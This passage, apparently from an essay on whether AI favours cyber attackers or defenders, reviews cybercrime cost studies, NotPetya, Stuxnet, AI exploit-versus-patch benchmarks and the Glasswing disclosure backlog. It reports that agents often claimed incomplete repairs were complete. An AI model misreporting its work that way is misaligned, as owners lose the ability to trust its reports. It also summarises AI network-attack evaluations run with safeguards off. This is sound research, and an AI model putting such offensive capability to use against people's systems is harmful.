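*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compared criminals' earnings with the costs to everyone else. In 2010 one botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its owners around $2.7 million. The world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. If other spammers earned at the same rate, defenders spent about 120 times what all spammers earned. For crimes that exist only because of computers, Anderson and colleagues thought indirect losses and defence together might be ten times what the criminals earned.

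Clayton (2020), a co-author, gave the results per person in a talk. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars, and fraud that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars. Purely computer-based crime cost about 10 cents, while defence cost about $100. Much of the defence spending presumably also guards against online fraud. If so, defence costs between one and ten times as much as the crime it guards against, rather than the 1,000 times suggested by comparing $100 with 10 cents.

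The group repeated the study in 2019 as *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* and found that about half of all property crime was now online. According to the researchers' own account, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the overall pattern was much the same even though people had moved from PCs to phones and from their own machines to cloud services. Payment fraud had doubled but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

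These figures use criminals' income rather than their spending, so they are not true cost ratios. A profitable criminal spends less than he earns, so using his costs would make the ratio higher. But spam earns so little partly because filters stop most of it. Without filters, spammers might earn far more, and the $1 billion would look much better spent. The $1 billion also protected roughly two billion internet users, at about 50 cents each.

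Anderson and colleagues recommended spending less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. Defence was expensive partly because defenders were spending on the wrong measures. A small number of gangs were responsible for many of the attacks, so jailing one gang could protect millions of people who had bought no security products.

### The bill for NotPetya

Criminals who want money usually need their victims to keep functioning. The people behind NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, apparently had no such need. The program displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then reached companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

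American officials put the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million, including business it lost while its systems were down. Its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They also needed the records that control who can log in to the network, and the only surviving copy was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had happened to disconnect before NotPetya could reach it.

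Nobody has published what NotPetya cost to make. Even if it cost $10 million, the damage was 1,000 times greater, and repairs alone almost certainly cost victims more than the attackers spent. So premise 2 is very probably true of repair in this attack.

Destruction was less clearly cheaper than prevention. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a patch for flaws that the malware used. The patch didn't protect everyone who installed it, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords. But an offline backup of the login records would have cost Maersk very little.

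Full recovery was possible because most of the damage was to software and data. Bellovin, in *The Economics of Cyberwar*, considers fast recovery an acceptable second choice for the financial system, but not for systems where nobody can correct the effects of an attack, which need much stronger protection.

### What it cost to sabotage a uranium plant

Physical damage is harder to undo, but may also be much harder to cause. The United States and Israel used a program called Stuxnet to sabotage the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies, estimated its costs and benefits in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she summarises her finding that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran probably spent only tens of millions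 on defence. Defence would then have cost about a tenth as much as the attack, which strongly favours the defender.

The attackers behind Stuxnet spent most of their money on intelligence. To sabotage a machine precisely, an attacker has to break into the computer that controls it and understand the physical process. Engineers often pass on that understanding without writing it down, so getting it took spies on the ground, as Slayton explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). She estimates that, despite this expense, Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

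Ralph Langner, a security consultant who analysed Stuxnet, estimated that it cost about $10 million to develop. He thought it had achieved roughly as much as an air strike, which an Israeli official had expected to cause a delay of two or three years. Langner's figure covers only development, whereas Slayton's also includes intelligence. The intelligence belongs in the total because Stuxnet could not have worked without it, though some of it may also have been useful for other purposes. Leaving it out could make attack look as cheap as defence, or cheaper.

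Iran's spending also doesn't show what preventing the attack would have cost, because its defences failed to keep Stuxnet out. The true ratio for prevention could therefore be higher than one tenth. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, agrees with Slayton that serious attacks are difficult and costly, but objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Natanz was an isolated plant with cheap security measures, and the operation against it was enormous. Slayton replied that she chose Stuxnet because it was influential, not because it was typical.

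Slayton calls her figures order-of-magnitude estimates and doubts that anyone can do much better. Successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts and dead ends, so the public record makes attacks look cheaper than they were. She asked an organiser of a cyber defence exercise run by the US National Security Agency how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers hadn't collected the data, partly because counting attempts would have distracted the attackers, and they didn't think the exercise was realistic enough anyway. Lohn (2025) writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million.

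Slayton argues that the costs of attack and defence depend on how complicated each side's goal is and how well its organisation manages complicated technology, so no single balance holds for all of computer security. In her view, attackers seemed to have the advantage mostly because they had simpler goals and defenders were badly managed. Cost may not decide whether an attack happens. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on the attack or on stopping it.

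### Attacks that fail or never pay

An attacker who wants more than a quick theft has to get in, find the right machines and stay hidden, often for months. Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Two of the arguments for defenders are that they can watch their own networks and decide how to arrange them. Each step of a long attack has to work, and each gives the defender another chance to notice the intruder.

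This helps only defenders who are watching and can react in time. Many small firms had nobody watching, and NotPetya spread through whole networks within minutes. Some attackers also lose much more than others when they are caught. A spy agency may lose an exploit and an access route that took years to prepare, whereas a spammer moves on to the next address.

Criminals who attack many people at once have to make a profit on average. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used this in 2011 to explain why most internet users came to no harm each year, even though many ignored security advice. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, and a criminal who knew the name could empty their accounts. But learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the criminal could take from the few accounts those names would open.

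Suppose a criminal must do $5 of work to learn the name of a person's dog, and the name opens one account in 200, with $500 in it. The criminal earns an average of $2.50 per person and spends $5, so nobody does this for a living, even though a dog's name would open thousands of accounts. Only the cost of the criminal's time protects these people. If the work cost 50 cents, the same attack would make a profit of $2 per person with no change in anyone's security. An attacker who wants to cause damage, as NotPetya's makers apparently did, doesn't need to make a profit.

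## Can AI systems exploit software flaws before they can fix them?

AI can save criminals time, but it can do the same for the programmers who fix software. Premise 3 is that harmful tasks require less ability from AI systems than the matching protective tasks. The most direct test is to give an AI system the same flaws to exploit and, separately, to patch, then compare its success rates. In experiments since 2025, AI systems were sometimes better at exploiting flaws and sometimes better at patching them. Changing the tools or the standard of success sometimes reversed the result.

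### How researchers grade attack and repair

An attack is easy to grade because running it shows whether it works. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a repair is harder to grade. A patch may stop one version of an attack but not others, or it may work by disabling the feature that contained the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark BountyBench, which includes the deleted Lunary project, has three tasks. In the exploit task, an agent reads a description of a flaw and must write an attack that works on the flawed software but fails on a repaired copy. In the patch task, it must block the researchers' own attack without breaking the product. In the detection task, it gets no description and must submit an attack that either does obvious damage, such as taking down the server, or works on the current software but fails on a copy in which the researchers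 have fixed a known flaw.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an accepted patch may still break something or leave part of the flaw unfixed, because people wrote the tests and could not anticipate every problem. Patch scores are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, so the detection score isn't evidence that AI favors either side. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents that are better at finding flaws will let defenders patch sooner. The fairest test of premise 3 therefore compares exploiting a known flaw with patching it, although exploiting also has defensive uses. A company that receives a report of a flaw usually has to reproduce the attack to check whether the report is true.

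### When the agent knows the flaw

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents in 2025, giving each up to three attempts per task. Three agents used coding tools sold by AI companies, which have special functions for reading and editing files. These agents patched 87.5 to 90 percent of the flaws and exploited 32.5 to 57.5 percent. The other five used a simple program the researchers wrote to let a model type commands into a terminal. They patched 35 to 60 percent and exploited 37.5 to 67.5 percent.

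Two models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appeared in both groups.

| Model | Tools | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Company's coding tool | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 | Simple terminal | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Company's coding tool | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Simple terminal | 67.5% | 60% |

With the coding tools, both o3 and Claude were much better at repair than at attack. With the simple terminal, they were slightly better at attack, by one flaw out of 40 for o3 and three for Claude. Zhang and colleagues suggest that functions for editing files help an agent write patches but not attacks. Refusals may also have lowered the attack scores of the two OpenAI coding agents.

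The companies had built their coding tools for programmers, and those tools happened to suit defenders. An attacker could build better tools for attacking, and these scores don't measure how much that would help.

The models in that test are now obsolete. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. The agents got the same crash report whether they were asked to exploit a flaw or fix it.

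| Model | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Repair minus attack, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% | +7 (−2 to +15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% | −11 (−18 to −5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% | −23 (−38 to −7) |

Two of the models were clearly better at attacking flaws than repairing them. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been better at repair, but the difference could be chance. Some kinds of flaw were much harder to repair than to attack. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 programs that kept using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11 of them.

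The two OpenAI models used the same tools, so their scores give a rough idea of the threshold gap. The gap's sign depends on the success rate required, even for the same flaws, models and tools. At 80 percent, repair came first, because GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that rate for repair but not for attack. At 90 percent, attack came first, because GPT-5.5 had reached that rate for attack and neither model had reached it for repair. GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more successful repairs. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this is what one would expect if adequate patches are easy to write for most flaws and very hard for the last few.

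Both tasks were easier than attacking or repairing software in practice. An attack counted if it reproduced the visible signs of the flaw, such as a crash, which falls far short of taking control of a computer. *ExploitGym* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step by giving agents an input that triggers one of 898 real flaws and scoring whether they can turn it into a working exploit. The best models exploited some of the flaws, but Bursztein and colleagues still found exploitation challenging for them. For repairs, Heldt and colleagues accepted a patch if the program could be built and no longer showed the signs of the flaw, so a patch that also disabled something useful could pass.

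### When the agent has to find the flaw

The best agent in BountyBench found five of the 40 flaws (12.5 percent). Telling the agents the general type of weakness raised the total rewards for the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested finding and patching together on a much larger scale. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the seven finalists searched 54 million lines of code in which DARPA had planted 70 flaws. Together they found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), or about 80 percent of those they found. Patching took 45 minutes on average, according to Axios. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37 percent, according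 to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

The finalists also discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs, according to CyberScoop. An average repair rate can therefore be very misleading about a particular program. The overall figures also overstate how well individual systems performed, because a flaw counted as found if any of the seven teams found it. The published totals cover only finding and patching, so they show that repair lagged behind discovery but not that attack was ahead of repair.

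CWE-bench, from November 2026, measures how well current models find and fix flaws on their own. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted flaws in real open-source programs to make 250 tasks. They tell the agent what the program needs protection against, but not what kind of flaw it contains, where it is or how many places need fixing. The agent passes only if its patch blocks the researchers' attacks and the program's normal functions still work. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 64 percent. With four attempts at each task, they solved 79 and 73 percent of the tasks at least once.

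These scores aren't directly comparable with the 12.5 percent from BountyBench, since a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one the original programmers missed. But the improvement is so large that finding flaws is probably a much smaller obstacle for both attackers and defenders than it was in 2025.

Repair has also become cheap. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.85 on average, or about $2.76 per successful repair. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58 percent of attempts at $0.04 each, or about $0.07 per successful repair. A small company could afford to check its code every day at that price. These figures cover the cost of running the models, but not of paying staff to review the patches.

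A defender facing an unknown flaw would struggle to match the scores for four attempts, because it would have no test to show which of its four patches works.

### Stealing from smart contracts

The best-known evidence that AI is better at exploiting flaws than fixing them comes from smart contracts. These are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger where thefts usually can't be reversed. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether agents can find, patch and exploit serious flaws in these contracts. In the exploit task, the agent must drain money from a contract on a private copy of a blockchain.

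OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.3-Codex model scored 71.0 percent on the benchmark's exploit task, while the official version of the paper gives 72.2 percent. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the same model had the best patching score, 41.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6 percent. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* concludes that exploitation was ahead of both detection and repair.

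The three scores come from different sets of flaws. By Cantina's count, the detection task covered 120 flaws, the patch task 45 and the exploit task 24. The best agent earned credit for exploiting about 17 flaws and patching about 19. If the 24 flaws in the exploit task were unusually easy, the agent might have patched them as often as it exploited them. The headline percentages can't rule this out, so they are not evidence for premise 3.

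OpenAI explains the high exploit score differently. An agent trying to steal money has a clear goal and can keep going until the money is gone. In the detection task, agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw, though the contract had more. In the patch task, they had to remove a subtle flaw without breaking anything. If OpenAI is right, part of the difference in scores comes from how agents decide they have finished, and better instructions might reduce that difference.

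Hints reduced the difference considerably. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment from the original study in which GPT-5.2 patched 90.2 percent of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. In another experiment, hints raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent. Once someone had found the flaw, agents could usually exploit or patch it.

#### Tests on fresh thefts

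Peng and colleagues repeated the detection and exploit tasks with more combinations of models and tools. The best detection score hardly changed, at 47.5 percent, but the best exploit score fell to 61.1 percent, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored at most 49.7 percent. They ran most combinations only once, so small differences mean little. Skill at one task also did not predict skill at the other well. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 at finding flaws and tied for fourth of 15 at exploiting them. This is a problem for premise 3, which assumes that researchers can place AI systems on a single scale of ability.

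The researchers then collected 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model in the test, so no model could have learned about them in training. The best agent found the flaw in 65 percent of the cases it completed. Five agents then tried to exploit each of the 22 flaws, with six hours per attempt, and all 110 failed. The agents often understood parts of a contract but couldn't put together the long series of transactions needed to make a profit.

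On these contracts, early 2026 models could give defenders useful warnings before they could carry out the theft. If the 90.2 percent figure applies here, a correct warning gives a developer most of what a patch requires. But Peng and colleagues did not test patching on the 22 cases or count false alarms, which can waste a lot of a developer's time. The attack task was also stricter than EVMbench's, since the agents had to work from a snapshot of the real blockchain and end with a profit. Attack ability has risen so much since March 2026 that the zero result may already be out of date.

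#### Faults in the data

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that checks smart contracts for flaws, criticized EVMbench on two grounds. Most of the flaws it tests for came from public audits in 2024 and 2025, which the models had probably seen in training, so an agent might remember a flaw instead of finding it. OpenZeppelin also examined some of the newest entries and found four supposedly serious flaws that nobody can exploit, so an agent that rightly ignores them loses marks for detection.

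The four invalid flaws could lower a perfect detector's score by only about three points out of 100, though OpenZeppelin didn't check the whole dataset. Memorisation matters more, but it doesn't clearly favour exploiting or fixing, because a public audit can reveal how to do both. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, but its claims about the four flaws are specific enough for other experts to check.

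### Repairs that don't last

Heldt and colleagues avoided the memory problem by testing seven AI systems on five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solutions. Some were real flaws that the software's makers had not yet patched. A repair also had to keep the software working. Repair scored higher than attack in two of the five cases and lower in the other three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for repair.

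Whether attack or repair scored higher also depended on the model. On a scale from zero to one, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair. Equal scores for attack and repair may not represent equal achievements, so small differences are hard to interpret. In a separate experiment with the newer GPT-6 Sol, repair led by 0.07 over 15 pairs of runs, but attack led by 0.17 when one piece of software was left out. Repair led in both of the study's sets of cryptographic challenges.

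The researchers then tested the defences against further attacks. In 92 of 524 tests, or 18 percent, another attack worked after the agent had stopped the original one. Some of these tests took place before the agents had finished their work, so the failure rate for finished patches could be different.

In another experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch and try to get around it. The attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. An attacker also won whenever the patch broke the program, so these wins were not necessarily all successful attacks. The 117 results are also not independent, because the agents carried on from one round to the next. Still, the defending agents very rarely produced a patch that both kept the program working and withstood an attacker who could study it.

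The agents also couldn't reliably tell when they had failed. In 12 runs on the unpublished flaws, an agent reported a complete repair and the researchers had a score to check the report against. Nine of those repairs were incomplete. A company that relied on an agent's report could think it was protected when it wasn't.

Premise 3 is therefore false for patching if a patch only has to stop a known attack, since several systems were at least as good at stopping such an attack as at carrying it out. It has much more support if the patch must also withstand new attacks and keep the software working, as the software's owner needs it to.

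### Attacks on whole computers and networks

Patching one flaw is only part of defending a computer. In the contests described in *Cybersecurity AI*, each of two teams had an agent attacking the other team's machine and an agent defending its own. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and each of the 23 matches lasted 15 minutes. The 46 team performances had these results:

| Result | Share of teams |
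|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 28% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 24% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 15% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers by the easiest standard, but not by the one that required services to stay up. There, the results are compatible with anything from a 22-percentage-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The time limit probably hurt attackers, who needed several steps to take over a machine, while defenders began with full control of theirs. The strictest standard also gives defenders credit when an attack failed only because the attacker was incompetent.

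Tests on simulated company networks last longer and use stronger models, but they measure only attack. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of one such attack, at about £65 an attempt, but that none could finish it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also describes a July test of a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models finished it six or seven times out of ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, finished it once in ten attempts.

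The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

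Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The test network also had no defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre had found in March that attacks by AI models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Newer models may be quieter, but a test without defenders can't show whether they are. The lack of defenders does make the test more realistic for small firms with no security staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

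Zero Energy shows that attack ability rose very quickly in 2026, but premise 3 also depends on how quickly defensive ability rose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, has the same limitation. It found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of a set of hard attack challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's 64 percent on CWE-bench doesn't mean that it is better at defence than attack, because the two sets of tasks have nothing in common. A matching test of defence would have GPT-6.2 Astra guard Zero Energy against another copy of itself while the company's normal work continued.

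## What happened when AI found software flaws faster than people could fix them

Premise 4 is that protective abilities are put to use more slowly than harmful ones. The best evidence on this comes from 2026, when AI companies and their partners began searching much of the world's important software for flaws. AI models found possible flaws much faster than people could check and fix them, especially in programs that volunteers maintain. Companies that owned their code seem to have kept up far better.

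### From discovery to installation

After an AI system finds a flaw, someone has to check that it is real, judge how serious it is and report it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the program. The maintainers then write a patch, test it and release a new version. People who run the program, including companies that have built it into their own products, are protected only once they install that version.

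People who find flaws usually keep the details secret during this process. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner. The wait gives users time to update. But a patch can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the new code with the old. Once a patch is released, attackers can therefore try to exploit the flaw before users install it.

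### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released publicly, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only this part of the work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without the fixes appearing in Anthropic's public record.

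By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or 6 percent, according to figures quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, the date of its latest count, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws, or 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026).

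| Step | Who does it | Total by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a possible flaw | Anthropic's Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checking it | Six outside security firms | 6,376 checked, of which 6,009 were real |
| Reporting it | The security firms, or Anthropic directly | 1,862 after an outside check, 3,225 without one |
| Patching it and releasing the patch | The software's maintainers | 629 |
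| Installing the patch | Everyone who uses the software | Unknown |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, the total number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. A change in how Anthropic counts flaws also helped to raise the patched share. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that many of the flaws the company had reported duplicated its other findings, so it stopped counting the duplicates in November.

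Fixing flaws was a bottleneck, and so was reporting them to maintainers. The security firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had reported. Maintainers already knew about some of these, but Anthropic says many others had not been reported yet because nobody had the capacity to do it.

### Why so few flaws had patches

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day window, so more patches would follow. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and may miss some. Many maintainers also had too much to do, as they were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

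The 90-day window can't explain much of the backlog that remained in November. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some may not have needed one, though. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without checking them, at the maintainers' request, so the batch probably included false alarms as well as duplicates.

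Maintainers seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 (14 percent) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, but only 22 (2 percent) of the other 1,066. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, which suggests that the work is manageable once somebody starts it. But the average presumably covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the flaws that were taking longest.

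Anthropic has since tried to reduce the delay caused by checking. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had been able to review only about 6,000. The new service sends reports to projects that ask for them as soon as a model finishes its scan, with no human review, so maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

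Money may help with patching. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers, and according to TNW (2026) the grants will pay for patching and for automating it. But the fund provides credits for using Claude, which don't give unpaid maintainers more time. A person still has to approve every patch in Anthropic's scanning product. That rule is sensible, because the agents that Heldt and colleagues tested often reported incomplete repairs as complete.

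### Doubts about the figures

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it weird that almost none of the flaws in the early results had patches, and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether a flaw is real or how serious it is.

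In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, calculated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through the 23,019 possible flaws it had found by then. By November the backlog was longer, because the models had found almost 15,000 more possible flaws while the number of reports had grown by about 3,500.

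VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen explains that this figure covers only the flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. That broader count was 421 in September, so maintainers had released about 200 patches since then.

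VulnCheck has a stronger case on the quality of the reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

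Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of its findings are real covers only those the security firms checked, about one in six. The 94.2 percent includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so maintainers can still waste a lot of work when the percentage is high. In an earlier case, curl's lead developer spent hours on five "confirmed" flaws and was left with one minor flaw.

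A low patch rate is less alarming if many of the flaws are minor, because maintainers are right to fix harmless flaws later. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which Garrity takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had succeeded in preventing attacks. It also excludes attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that are still secret.

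### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed flaws much faster. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 flaws that Mozilla found with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside to keep up.

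Business customers also patched flaws quickly. Anthropic reported in May that they had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day in the open-source projects between May and November. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because these firms were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

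This is not a controlled comparison. Anthropic didn't publish the number of firms, the severity of the flaws, or how many other flaws the firms found but didn't fix. But a better model can't explain the firms' speed, because Opus 4.7 was worse at finding sophisticated flaws than the model used on the open-source projects.

Mozilla thinks attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw that automated tools had missed. That advantage shrinks if AI can cheaply find every flaw that people can. Mozilla argues that a program has a finite number of flaws and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It also doubts that future AI will discover entirely new kinds of flaws, because Mythos Preview had found no flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found.

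Mozilla found many more flaws with the newer model, and its fixes rose from 22 to 271, but that increase doesn't show that Firefox is running out of flaws. Better evidence would be a large drop in the number found by a later search that was at least as thorough, like the decline in reported flaws in OpenBSD. Mozilla also admits that if AI-written code becomes too complicated for people to understand, the number of flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them.

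Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla comes closer to meeting this condition than most software makers. A hospital equipment maker could fix its code just as fast and still wait more than a year for hospitals to install the update.

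### How soon attackers use a known flaw

Attackers can be much faster than that. On 3 December 2025 the public learned of React2Shell, a maximum-severity flaw in software that many websites run on. A patch came out the same day, and somebody published a working exploit within the next 30 hours, according to *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026).

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported that groups linked to China began exploiting the flaw within hours. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, saw its first attempts later, on 5 December, according to its report *React2Shell Exploitation Consolidates*. Each company sees only part of the internet, so the earlier observation is the better guide to when attacks began.

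Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026) reports that GreyNoise had recorded more than 8.1 million attack sessions from over 8,000 internet addresses by 7 January. Most of these attempts may have failed.

JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency team, describes one of the successful attacks. Attackers were trying to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on the victim's server two days after the disclosure, so an organisation that installed every patch within a week would have been too late. Several groups of attackers got into the same machine, and one of them defaced the website. The attack was discovered only on 7 December, when a user of the service reported a problem.

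CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36 percent of them, within the first week for another 27 percent, and within 30 days for another 22 percent. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports a similar finding by the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Both sets of figures leave out the many flaws that attackers never exploit, so they don't show that most flaws are attacked within a week. But defenders often can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

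Attackers were faster than most defenders even before AI systems could exploit software flaws. In 2021, they exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, within hours of its disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is now measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

An old flaw can also become dangerous again. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) records a day in September 2026 when the number of sources attacking two known flaws jumped from fewer than ten to several hundred. An organisation that has put off installing a patch for years without trouble may therefore have very little warning of an attack.

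Even instant patching wouldn't stop every attack. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* (2026) describes an attempt on 24 September to exploit a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment before the flaw was publicly disclosed. GreyNoise flagged the attempt as malicious within seconds, before anyone had written a rule to detect that particular attack. AWS also describes a Russian campaign that came to rely less on software flaws and mainly on badly configured devices, which need correct setup rather than patches.

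### Organisations that install patches late

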